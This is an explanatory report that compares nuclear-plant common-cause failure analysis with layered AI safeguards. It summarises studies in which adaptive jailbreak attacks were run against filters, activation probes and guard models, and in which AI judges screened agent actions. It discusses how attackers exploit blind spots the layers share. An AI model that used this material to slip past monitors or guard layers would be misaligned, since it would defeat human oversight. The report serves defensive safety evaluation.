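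In a second design, two of the divisions run a different program, and the estimated probability that all eight processors fail together falls from about 30 in a million to 15 in a million. Nearly all of this improvement comes from an assumption that defects common to both programs cause failures half as often as all the defects in the first program. INL had no design information for the second program to support that assumption. The equivalent for AI safeguards would be to guess how much two models' weaknesses overlap and report the guess as the benefit of using both.

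### Few failures to test the numbers against

Bao and colleagues called their original software table "a preliminary solution", and its weights are based on judgement. In the revision, they acknowledge that they have not thoroughly validated the method because data on software common-cause failures are lacking. They recommend that a group of experts do the scoring, since one person's interpretation could affect the result.

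Bao and colleagues argue for using numbers anyway, because the alternatives may be worse. Without data, an analyst can either rely on expert judgement or assume that every channel fails together. The pessimistic assumption gives a designer no credit for improvements and can lead to spending on diversity that barely reduces the plant's risk. They also argue that scores are useful for comparing designs, because the same method applies to each.

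A fair comparison still requires the right weights. Suppose one system has identical software and an E in every other row, while another has an A for both man-machine interface and tests and an E in every other row. The original software table gives both systems a β of 0.24. Under Humphreys's hardware weights, the second system's β is more than twice the first's.

The figures also affect estimates for the whole plant. In the revised study's diverse design, 40% of the estimated probability that the reactor trip system fails comes from one scenario, in which software disables all the logic processors at once and the operator also fails to respond.

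In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma, also of INL, review the laboratory's earlier work. They credit a 2021 report from the same programme for its structured treatment of common-cause failures but criticise it for relying on a hypothetical range of beta factors. They conclude that this reliance limits the report's use in licensing, where empirical data are essential.

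The data are scarce. Among 1,580 event reports that US plants filed with the regulator between 2016 and 2023, Liu and Ma confirmed 43 that involved digital control systems. Of those, 20 were software failures. A separate industry database has many more digital failures, but the cause is unknown for 88.5% of those involving hardware.

The NRC report describes an Electric Power Research Institute study of 49 events in safety-related digital systems between 1987 and 2006. In 27 of them, redundant channels had a defect in common, but no event was an actual common-cause failure of a whole system. The estimate of β would therefore be about 0.55 if shared defects were counted and zero if only complete system failures were. Neither figure can test the software table, because software design was a minor cause of the events and plants rarely need their safety systems to act.

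Later work has not removed the obstacle. In *Analyzing Hardware and Software Common Cause Failures* (2023), Pandit, Earthperson and colleagues tried to obtain common-cause parameters by modelling how errors spread through a system's control and data flows. This approach relies less on graded judgements but still requires assumptions about the errors. *A Web-Based Tool for Quantitative Risk Assessment of Digital I&C Systems*, by Wang, Shorthill and colleagues, describes a web application that includes INL's software-failure method and common-cause modelling. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) still describes the reliability of digital systems as difficult to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and engineers do not classify failures consistently.

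## Seven jailbreak safeguards measured under attack

Nuclear engineers lack data on joint software failures because their protection systems rarely fail. Researchers can make AI safeguards fail much more often by attacking them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* with seven safeguards around two open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. They used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and attacked each safeguard separately, then several combinations.

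The attacks were adaptive, and an automated grader judged whether the model's response was harmful. A miss in this study is a harmful response, so the attack had to get past both the safeguard and the model's refusal training.

The main target was Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a weakly aligned model with little resistance of its own to harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against it. Each figure covers 300 attempts over three runs.

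| Safeguard | How it works | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts containing improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual surface statistics | 74% | 24% |
| Early-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity, at an early stage of processing | 75% | 21% |
| Mid-layer probe | Does the same at a middle stage | 73% | 21% |
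| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that steers the model towards refusing | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the responses | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Screens prompts and responses with a separate classifier | 3% | 19% |

The second attack had about a thirtieth of the first one's budget, which probably explains most of its lower figures.

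Only the guard model made a large difference against the first attack. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five had no measurable effect. Some of those five work well on easier inputs. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from a non-adaptive attack, and the mid-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 requests in their original wording. Neither blocked any of the prompts that the first adaptive attack tailored to it.

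### Three meanings of failing together

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that people tend to treat as one.

The first question is whether the same requests can get past each safeguard. The researchers attacked each safeguard separately and compared the lists of requests that succeeded. The successful prompts differ, so a request can appear on two safeguards' lists even if no single prompt defeats both.

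The second is whether two safeguards fail on the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from the attacks on the seven safeguards and the unprotected model, then ran every prompt through every safeguard.

The third is what gets through the assembled stack when an attacker targets all of it at once.

The beta factor is defined in terms of the second quantity. For hardware, the second quantity usually determines the third, because wiring two pressure sensors into one system does not change what either sensor reads, and the pressure in a vessel does not depend on which sensors an engineer has installed. Neither condition holds for an AI stack under attack. The attacker writes prompts for the whole stack, and some safeguards alter the text that others inspect. Deployers care about what gets through the stack, so a useful beta factor for AI safeguards would have to predict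 the third quantity.

### The same requests succeed without any safeguards

The seven safeguards form 21 pairs, 15 of which exclude the guard model. Across those 15, φ (the correlation between two layers' misses) ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 for the first quantity. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that the safeguards share serious weaknesses.

However, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times against the unprotected model and compared the runs. The lists of successful requests had an average correlation of 0.620. There was no safeguard to fail, so the correlation must come from the requests, the model, the attack and the grader. Five of the 15 pairs were above 0.620 and ten were below it. The largest excess was 0.026, which is small compared with the spread of the three correlations that were averaged (0.564 to 0.658). Therefore, no pair can be distinguished from the level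 that the attack reaches without a safeguard.

The safeguards are still far from independent. The attack succeeded against the likelihood filter on 72% of requests and against the token-anomaly filter on 74%. If the two filters were independent, the attack would be expected to get past both on 53% of requests, but it could do so on 65%. The study cannot establish that anything specific to this pair of filters caused the excess.

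The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower correlations, from 0.014 to 0.110. This is weak evidence of diversity, because the first attack beat the guard model only nine times in 300 attempts. For miss rates of 3% and 72%, the highest possible φ is about 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter reached that maximum, so nearly every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter.

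Most of the correlation among the other 15 pairs comes from shared difficulty. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. In a second method, which fits a difficulty level for each request, difficulty accounts for 83% of the correlation.

The two probes are the closest test of a checklist's logic. They read the same network and were trained on the same examples, so an assessor would give them a poor score for diversity. They did have the highest φ of any pair, both before controlling for difficulty (0.646) and after (0.268). But 0.646 is only 0.026 above the no-safeguard level. The early-layer probe was also better at telling two collections of harmless text apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so some of the overlap may reflect the topics of the training examples.

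The probes had stood out more clearly in the August 2026 version of the study, which Alotaibi and Ahmed wrote with two other researchers. The probes' φ was 0.75, and no other pair's association survived a test for difficulty. But this result was fragile. When the researchers graded each response five times and took the majority, two more pairs survived. When they reset the filters' thresholds using outside data, only one pair survived, and its two safeguards work in different ways.

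### Identical results from inactive safeguards

On the 800 shared prompts, φ ranged from 0.016 to 1.000. The value of 1.000 was for the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe, which had identical results because neither blocked any prompts. The model's own response came through unchanged every time, so each safeguard also had a correlation of 1.000 with using no safeguard at all. Without this explanation, the value would look like a total common-cause failure.

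The same explanation covers most of the other pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated how closely each safeguard's results matched those of the unprotected model. In 18 of the 21 pairs, the pair's φ was within 0.040 of the lower of its two safeguards' figures. In the other three pairs, both safeguards changed how the model generated its response or blocked nearly everything, and φ was only 0.015 to 0.055 below the lower figure.

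The pairwise figures give a β of 100% for the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe. An engineer who saw only those figures might replace one of the two with something more diverse, but the thresholds are a more likely problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed set both safeguards, along with the token-anomaly filter and the other probe, to block about 1% of ordinary prompts. The same two mechanisms might have behaved quite differently at a stricter setting. These shared-prompt results also come from a single run, so their margin of error is unknown.

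### What got through the assembled stack

For each stack, Alotaibi and Ahmed first predicted the attack's success rate as the share of requests on which it had succeeded against every layer separately. They then attacked the assembled stack.

| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
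| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Mid-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of requests, more than the predicted 47.3%. Multiplying the six miss rates would have predicted about 14%. The strongest layer alone let through 64.7%, so the full stack improved on it by about 7 percentage points instead of the expected 17.

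None of the four pairs blocked more attacks than its stronger member did alone. The stronger layer's β was therefore effectively 100% in all four, including the two pairs whose members work in different ways. A checklist that gave those two pairs credit for diversity would have overestimated their protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers, but chance explains at least part of it. A request that succeeds in one run of the attack may fail in the next. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests and correlate at 0.620, the formula for φ implies that both succeed on only about 67%. That is 7 points below the true rate, even with no safeguard added. The four pairs had gaps of 7 to 9 points. Requiring success in six separate runs would lower the prediction further, so much of the 10-point gap for the six-layer stack may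 also be due to chance.

The evidence that the safeguards interact is stronger for false alarms. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of the seven safeguards alone on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83. The extra 23 were requests that no safeguard had refused alone, and their number was the same in all three runs. Two of the layers change what the model generates, so the probes read the activity of a model that is already responding differently. The guard model alone refused only 26 of the harmless requests, and it let through only slightly more harmful ones than the full stack did.

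The direction of the prediction error can also change. In the August version, single-layer results predicted that 19% of requests would get through the six-layer stack, but none did. The attack found no prompt that passed all six layers, though a better search might have. The November version used different filter thresholds and new attack runs, and 57% got through.

### The effect of refusal training

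Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily than Vicuna. With no added safeguards, the first attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 requests, compared with about 74 on Vicuna. The difference is a rough estimate of what refusal training contributes, although the models differ in other ways too. By this estimate, refusal training reduced attack success far more than any added safeguard except the guard model.

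It also had a drawback, since Llama-2 refused half of the benchmark's harmless requests before anyone added a safeguard, while Vicuna refused 8%. The figure of 15 also understates the danger. Alotaibi and Ahmed took the prompts that the attack had found against the perturbation aggregator and gave them to the unprotected model, where 42% succeeded.

Strong refusal training changes how much other safeguards add. The mid-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts on Llama-2, up from 30 on Vicuna. But the results with the probe correlated at 0.965 with the results without it, because it mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but its results correlated at 0.520 with those of the unprotected model, so it was stopping prompts that would have succeeded. Choosing between the two by block rate would therefore favor the probe,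 even though it mostly duplicates refusal training.

The correlations were harder to interpret on Llama-2. The three comparisons between runs on the unprotected model gave 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, a range too wide to use as a baseline for any pair of safeguards. Difficulty accounted for only 34% of the association between safeguards, compared with 71% on Vicuna, but the remaining correlation was almost the same on both models (0.187 on Llama-2 and 0.171 on Vicuna). The percentages differ mostly because Llama-2 had less correlation to explain, with an average φ of 0.285.

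None of 300 attempts got through the seven-layer stack on Llama-2. The six-layer stack let through 6.3%, slightly more than the refusal-priming prompt alone (5.3%) and almost five times the predicted 1.3%. On Vicuna, the six-layer stack's measured rate was only about 1.2 times the prediction. A developer therefore could not correct predictions made from single-layer results with one fixed multiplier, even for the same six safeguards under the same attack.

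### Small models and weak safeguards

Both targets are 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, far smaller and less capable than the systems companies now deploy. The study uses one set of 100 requests, covers only single-prompt attacks, and includes no company's actual safeguards. Its results may not transfer to long conversations or to prompt injection.

The grading is also imperfect. The grader gave a different harmfulness verdict 4.7% of the time when it graded the same response again. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses by hand, most of them hard cases, and counted 494 successful attacks, compared with 402 under the automated labels. Using the human labels raised the measured success rates by up to 6 points but did not change the main conclusion that no pair excluding the guard model exceeded the no-safeguard level.

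A deeper limitation is that this kind of measurement works best on poor safeguards, because a correlation needs a reasonable number of misses from both layers and a good safeguard produces few. The correlations were least informative about the guard model, which was the layer most worth keeping under the first attack.

### An opponent who looks for what the layers share

A beta factor treats shared causes of failure as accidents, but an intelligent attacker looks for them. Suppose two classifiers have a common blind spot that accounts for 1% of their misses on ordinary traffic, so β is 1% on that traffic. An attacker who discovers the blind spot can aim every prompt at it, making β 100% for those prompts. A checklist that scores the classifiers' design would give the same β in both cases because the design has not changed.

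Alotaibi and Ahmed accept much of this objection. They point out that models of coincident failure assume a fixed distribution of inputs, while here an opponent chooses the inputs and may know what the layers share.

The guard model let through 3% of requests under the first attack and 19% under the second, even though the second attack had a much smaller budget. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, the dependence measure φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 under the first attack and from 0.033 to 0.326 under the second, while the no-safeguard level fell from 0.620 to 0.296. Under both attacks, however, no pair was distinguishable from the no-safeguard level.

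Nuclear engineers leave deliberate attacks out of this kind of calculation. The American Nuclear Society's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) sets requirements for estimating the risk of reactor core damage. The only hazards it explicitly excludes are deliberate security threats such as sabotage and terrorism.

Security researchers address this problem by defining the number for a stated attacker and measuring it again when the attacker changes. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probabilities still apply to deliberate attacks because the defender does not know which attack will come next or whether it will succeed. Engineers once made the same objection to using probabilities for software, saying that its failures were systematic. Littlewood and Strigini think both objections confuse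 the mechanism of a failure with the defender's uncertainty about when failures will occur.

They recommend measuring safeguards separately for each type of attack, because attackers control the mix. For two layers, A and B:

joint miss rate = sum over attack types of [share of attacks of that type × (A's miss rate × B's miss rate + covariance within the type)]

The covariance is zero if one of the layers is equally likely to miss every attack of a given type. Suppose this is true for two types of attack, and each layer misses 2% of one type and 40% of the other. If both layers are weak against the same type, they jointly miss 16% of it and 0.04% of the other. An even mix gives a joint miss rate of about 8%, which an attacker can double by using only the type they are weak against. If the layers are weak against different types, they jointly miss 0.8% of each, so changing the mix doesn't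 help the attacker. A single average would hide whether an attacker can exploit the stack by switching methods.

This approach can cover only the types of attack the defender has thought to test. It also needs an estimate of the mix of attacks, which Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge is close to impossible to make for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They still see value in comparing designs, since one design may be better than another across a wide range of assumptions.

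Another option is to measure the attacker's effort. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) treats effort as the security counterpart of a component's time to failure. Its example is a motor controller with three encrypted channels, in which an attacker must break two channels to forge a command. Suppose the attacker has tried 10% of the possible keys. If all three channels use the same key, the chance of having succeeded is 10%. If each has its own randomly chosen key, the chance of having found at least two is 2.8%. But Gashi and colleagues found that separate keys do not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption, so the benefit of diversity depends on whether the designer expects attackers to guess keys or exploit such a weakness.

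Nuclear regulators test physical security against a specified attacker. The NRC began regular force-on-force inspections of commercial plants in 1991 to assess their protection against a "design basis threat", a description of the adversary that plant owners must be able to stop. It reviews that description periodically and revises it when necessary. An AI developer could attach a similar description to a beta factor and repeat the measurements whenever a new kind of attack appears. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that developers should treat any estimate obtained with a weaker attacker as an upper limit on how diverse the safeguards are.

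## Rule filters and AI judges checking an agent's actions

The safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested all protected a single language model, and most of them did little against a tailored attack. Yang tested layers that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as running a command, before the agent carries it out. The layers are of two very different kinds, a fixed rule filter and several AI judges, which are general language models prompted to decide whether an action is acceptable. They catch most of the dangerous actions, but nobody adapted the actions to get past them, so the results cover only ordinary misses.

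### The actions and the layers

Yang used 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 are labelled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions that need a warning. Only the 560 dangerous actions count towards the miss rates. Except where noted, a referral to a person counts as a catch.

The rule filter compares the text of an action with 174 fixed patterns and uses no AI model. The four judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three models from Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Each judge read the action, rated it on five kinds of risk and gave a verdict. Yang hid the human-written description that came with each action, because the descriptions of 126 of the 560 dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the threat.

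The actions came from three collections. The filter's developers had tuned it on the first, which has 300 actions. They wrote the 630 actions in the second later, but added a rule whenever one exposed a gap. The third has 189 actions in areas the default rules do not target, such as cloud accounts and databases.

### How many independent layers a stack is worth

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of equivalent layers:

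equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For example, if two layers each miss 10% of cases, the pair is equivalent to two independent layers when they jointly miss 1%, one and a half when they jointly miss 3.2%, and one when they jointly miss 10%.

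A stack cannot miss more than its strongest layer misses alone, so the measure has a floor:

floor = ln(lowest miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The lowest possible score is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates, and it rises as the rates diverge. For layers that miss 1% and 20% of cases, it is 1.48. A score of 1.5 for that pair would mean that the weaker layer catches almost nothing the stronger one misses, even though the score looks like half the benefit of a second layer. Yang therefore also places each pair on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (full independence).

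The table shows all ten pairs. The expected numbers come from multiplying the two miss rates.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses | Actual joint misses | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59, 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59, 95 | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59, 95 | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 8, 59 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
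| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 8, 59 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 8, 95 | 1.4 | 5 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| Rules and Haiku | 75, 59 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Opus | 75, 59 | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75, 95 | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 75, 8 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.36 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. Opus missed 49% of the actions that Haiku missed, nearly five times its overall miss rate.

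The rule filter alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions. It and Opus both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The filter missed 12% of the actions that Opus missed, about its usual rate. GPT-5.5 had few misses, partly because it referred 47 dangerous actions to a person, so the figures for pairs that include it are based on very small counts.

### Beta factors for the two kinds of pair

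Yang does not calculate beta factors. The conversion here is a new calculation from the published counts, using the two-layer formula from the background section. For Haiku and Opus, the equation is

5.18% = β × 10.54% + ((1 − β) × 10.54%)²

which gives a β of about 0.46. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate corresponds to a β between roughly 0.28 and 0.69.

A β of 0.46 is above the maximum on either hardware checklist (0.10 for IEC and 0.30 for Humphreys). It is close to the 0.43 that Idaho National Laboratory's original software table gave for eight processors running the same program. Two judges from one vendor would probably score higher on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, nearer 0.70.

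The rule filter and Opus have a geometric mean miss rate of 11.9%. With β at zero, the formula predicts a joint miss rate of 1.41%, slightly above the actual 1.25%, so the best estimate of β is zero. However, the top of the 95% interval for the joint miss rate corresponds to a β of about 0.12, higher than any value in the IEC tables. Even with 560 dangerous actions, Yang's data cannot show that β is low for this pair by engineering standards.

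The β for the judges also assumes that a common cause explains all of the excess overlap, but Yang could not establish how much of it comes from shared difficulty. Estimates of difficulty's share ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how Yang scored referrals. Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were a shared blind spot. Two judges missed the same action less often when it was disguised, but there were few such cases.

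Sonnet missed 26 of the 29 actions that Haiku and Opus both missed, so adding it as a third judge helped very little. A common cause would produce this result, but so would a group of actions that all three judges find very hard.

When Yang repeated the measurements with older versions of Sonnet and Opus, individual results changed a great deal but the overlap between layers changed much less, which favours the idea of a checklist. Sonnet 5 had missed 95 dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 4 harmless ones, whereas Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and raised 76 false alarms. With referrals counted as misses, judge pairs were worth 1.22 to 1.44 layers in the main measurements and 1.20 to 1.37 in the repeat. On the same basis, pairs of the rule filter and a judge were worth 1.86 to 2.09 layers and then 1.88 to 2.18. If dependence is generally more stable than miss rates, a developer could estimate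 it from design features and measure only the miss rates after each update.

### Limits of the near-zero result

Yang did not establish that the rule filter and the judges fail independently. The planned test used the odds ratio, which is 1 for independent layers, and required the whole 90% interval to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of the filter and a judge passed. For three of them, the data were too sparse for the pair to pass even with an odds ratio of exactly 1. For the fourth, the filter with Sonnet, the interval ran from 0.36 to 1.35.

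All four pairs passed a looser test that required φ below 0.30. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it despite an odds ratio of 8.5, so Yang rejected the test as unable to certify independence. The data support only the weaker claim that Yang detected no dependence between the filter and the judges.

A β near zero also does not show whether a layer works well. In the third collection, the rule filter missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. A filter that misses half of dangerous actions can at best roughly halve the number that a judge lets through, even if the two are completely independent. An assessor who scored the pair only on diversity would give the same β in all three collections.

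Improving the filter did not necessarily improve the stack. Yang tested an add-on set of cloud rules that cut the filter's misses in the third collection from 46 to 29. All four judges had already caught the 17 actions that the new rules caught, so the number of actions missed by both the filter and a given judge did not change. For Sonnet that number was three, so the share of the filter's misses that Sonnet also missed rose from 3 in 46 to 3 in 29. An engineer who kept β fixed as the filter's miss rate fell would have predicted a 37% drop in common-cause misses, but there was no drop.

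The contrast between the two kinds of pair was also weaker on another team's data. Yang ran the rule filter and the three Anthropic judges on a public collection of risky command-line code, using the older versions of Sonnet and Opus. With referrals counted as misses, each layer missed 60% to 77% of the 558 cases that all four judged. On the scale from 0 (floor) to 1 (independence), the mixed pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. The judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19, so the mixed pairs were still less dependent. Most of the mixed pairs' overlap tracked case difficulty.

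The evidence for combining different mechanisms comes from a single rule filter. Yang also tried a list of 50 forbidden patterns, but it missed 86% of the dangerous actions. The list's floor with each judge was at least 1.83, too close to 2 to tell overlap from independence. Nobody has run the same comparison on other kinds of rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, or on a guard classifier trained for the task.

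### Whether a different vendor counts as diversity

A checklist for AI judges would almost certainly ask whether they come from different vendors, since an assessor can easily check. Yang's results suggest that using different vendors should earn few points. On two of the three collections, pairs that combined a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, with one of the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, while pairs of Anthropic judges were worth 1.21 to 1.32. The gap nearly vanished when Yang counted referrals as misses (1.26 to 1.34 against 1.22 to 1.32). By comparison, DeepSeek's model and the rule filter together were worth 1.84.

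All three Anthropic judges missed the same 26 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5, a judge from another vendor, blocked 13 of them and referred 8 to a person. This helped, but its 50% block rate on these actions was below its 90% rate on dangerous actions overall. The rule filter caught 22 of the 26, or 85%, nearly the same as its overall rate of 87%.

Other researchers have found similarly small vendor effects on different tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli measures a panel by its number of effective votes:

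effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average φ)

The average φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Pairs from the same family had a φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell to 1.93 votes.

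The correct answers in this experiment were the majority choices of 100 people, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the overlap, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The family effect was larger on a second task, choosing the better of two responses, where φ was 0.11 higher within families than between them. Kohli's effective votes are not directly comparable with Yang's equivalent layers, because effective votes describe a panel that decides by majority, whereas any one layer in a stack can block an action.

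*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. After allowing for accuracy, sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on that leaderboard, and by 6.6 points on a larger one of 349 models. Agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

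Kim and colleagues' main measure is less informative about safeguards because it starts from questions that both models got wrong. Two judges that both wrongly allow an action have necessarily given the same wrong answer. The important quantity for a stack is how often its judges are wrong on the same case, which this measure does not capture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for accuracy when they compare models. They measure how often two models agree, subtract the agreement expected by chance from models with their accuracies, and divide by the largest excess possible. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised the overlap only slightly, so Goel and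 colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

If the trend extends to safeguards, replacing two judges with stronger ones would lower their miss rates but raise β. The joint miss rate would then fall by less than a developer would expect from the improvement in each judge.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six leading models in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different providers and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

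Differences in capability reduced the overlap in errors more than differences in vendor. Pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation (φ) of 0.07, far below the limit of roughly 0.5 set by their unequal error rates. But lower correlation did not produce the best panel. A majority vote of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven judges that included five small models.

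*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment. A judge from Google's Gemma family and a large judge from Alibaba's Qwen family made errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes.

Programming provides similar evidence. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used AI coding agents to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. Five agent systems, running 23 models between them, wrote the missile-interception program in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Over a million test inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

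Using a different agent system gave little protection against identical failures. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Among pairs from different systems, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, partly because 27 of the 48 programs never failed.

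Using different models is nevertheless better than using one model repeatedly. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model wrote all five. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. These results support giving points for different models but do not show that the models need to come from different companies.

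Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests that the vendor effect is weak because companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on a common earlier model, and test against the same benchmarks. A different vendor mainly guarantees a different training procedure. Rule-based tools have no training data to share, so Ghanem expects them to be independent for the faults they cover and useless for the rest. The rule filter's results fit this expectation, both in familiar areas and in the third collection. Ghanem argues that developers should measure dependence for each pair of systems, and again whenever a model changes.

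### An unannounced change of model

A developer can repeat a measurement after a model changes only if somebody notices the change. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for all 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. The switch followed a refusal in 12 of those batches, and in 36 the only sign of it was the model name recorded with each call. Yang draws no conclusion about why the switches happened.

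The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the third collection and 32% of those in the collection that developers had used to tune the rule filter. The judge therefore changed most often where the filter was weakest. In this instance, the overlap with the filter stayed near zero for both versions of Opus, and the same supplier's Haiku and Sonnet judges did not change.

The episode still reveals a coupling factor that an assessor could easily overlook. A supplier that can replace one judge without notice can do the same to every layer it hosts. If a developer had paired Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 in the hope that the two versions would make different mistakes, the substitutions Yang recorded would have put Opus 4.8 in both positions in 45% of the batches. An assessor completing the checklist from the design documents would still have given credit for two models.

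Companies that resell access to models can also switch models without telling customers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured such switches, including downgrades, at services that pass requests on to several vendors. A provider might also send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that no single response would reveal this, so its statistical test compares many responses with those expected from the advertised model. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Yang recommends recording the model name that the provider returns with every call, which costs less but works only if the provider reports the name truthfully.

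## Human reviewers and the dependence levels used in nuclear plants

Many AI safeguard stacks end with a human reviewer, but neither Alotaibi and Ahmed nor Yang tested one. Nuclear engineers have a scale for dependence between human errors, which Swain and Guttmann (1983) published in *Handbook of Human-Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The scale covers cases where one error makes the next more likely, whether the same person or a colleague performs the second task. For example, a technician who sets up test equipment incorrectly may then miscalibrate every instrument they test with it.

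### Five levels of dependence

Let p be the chance of an error on the second task in isolation. THERP has five formulas for the chance of that error once someone has failed the first task. The last column assumes the first task also has a 1% error rate.

| Level | Chance of a second error after a first | With p = 1% | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 5.95% | 0.0595% |
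| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 15.1% | 0.151% |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 0.505% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

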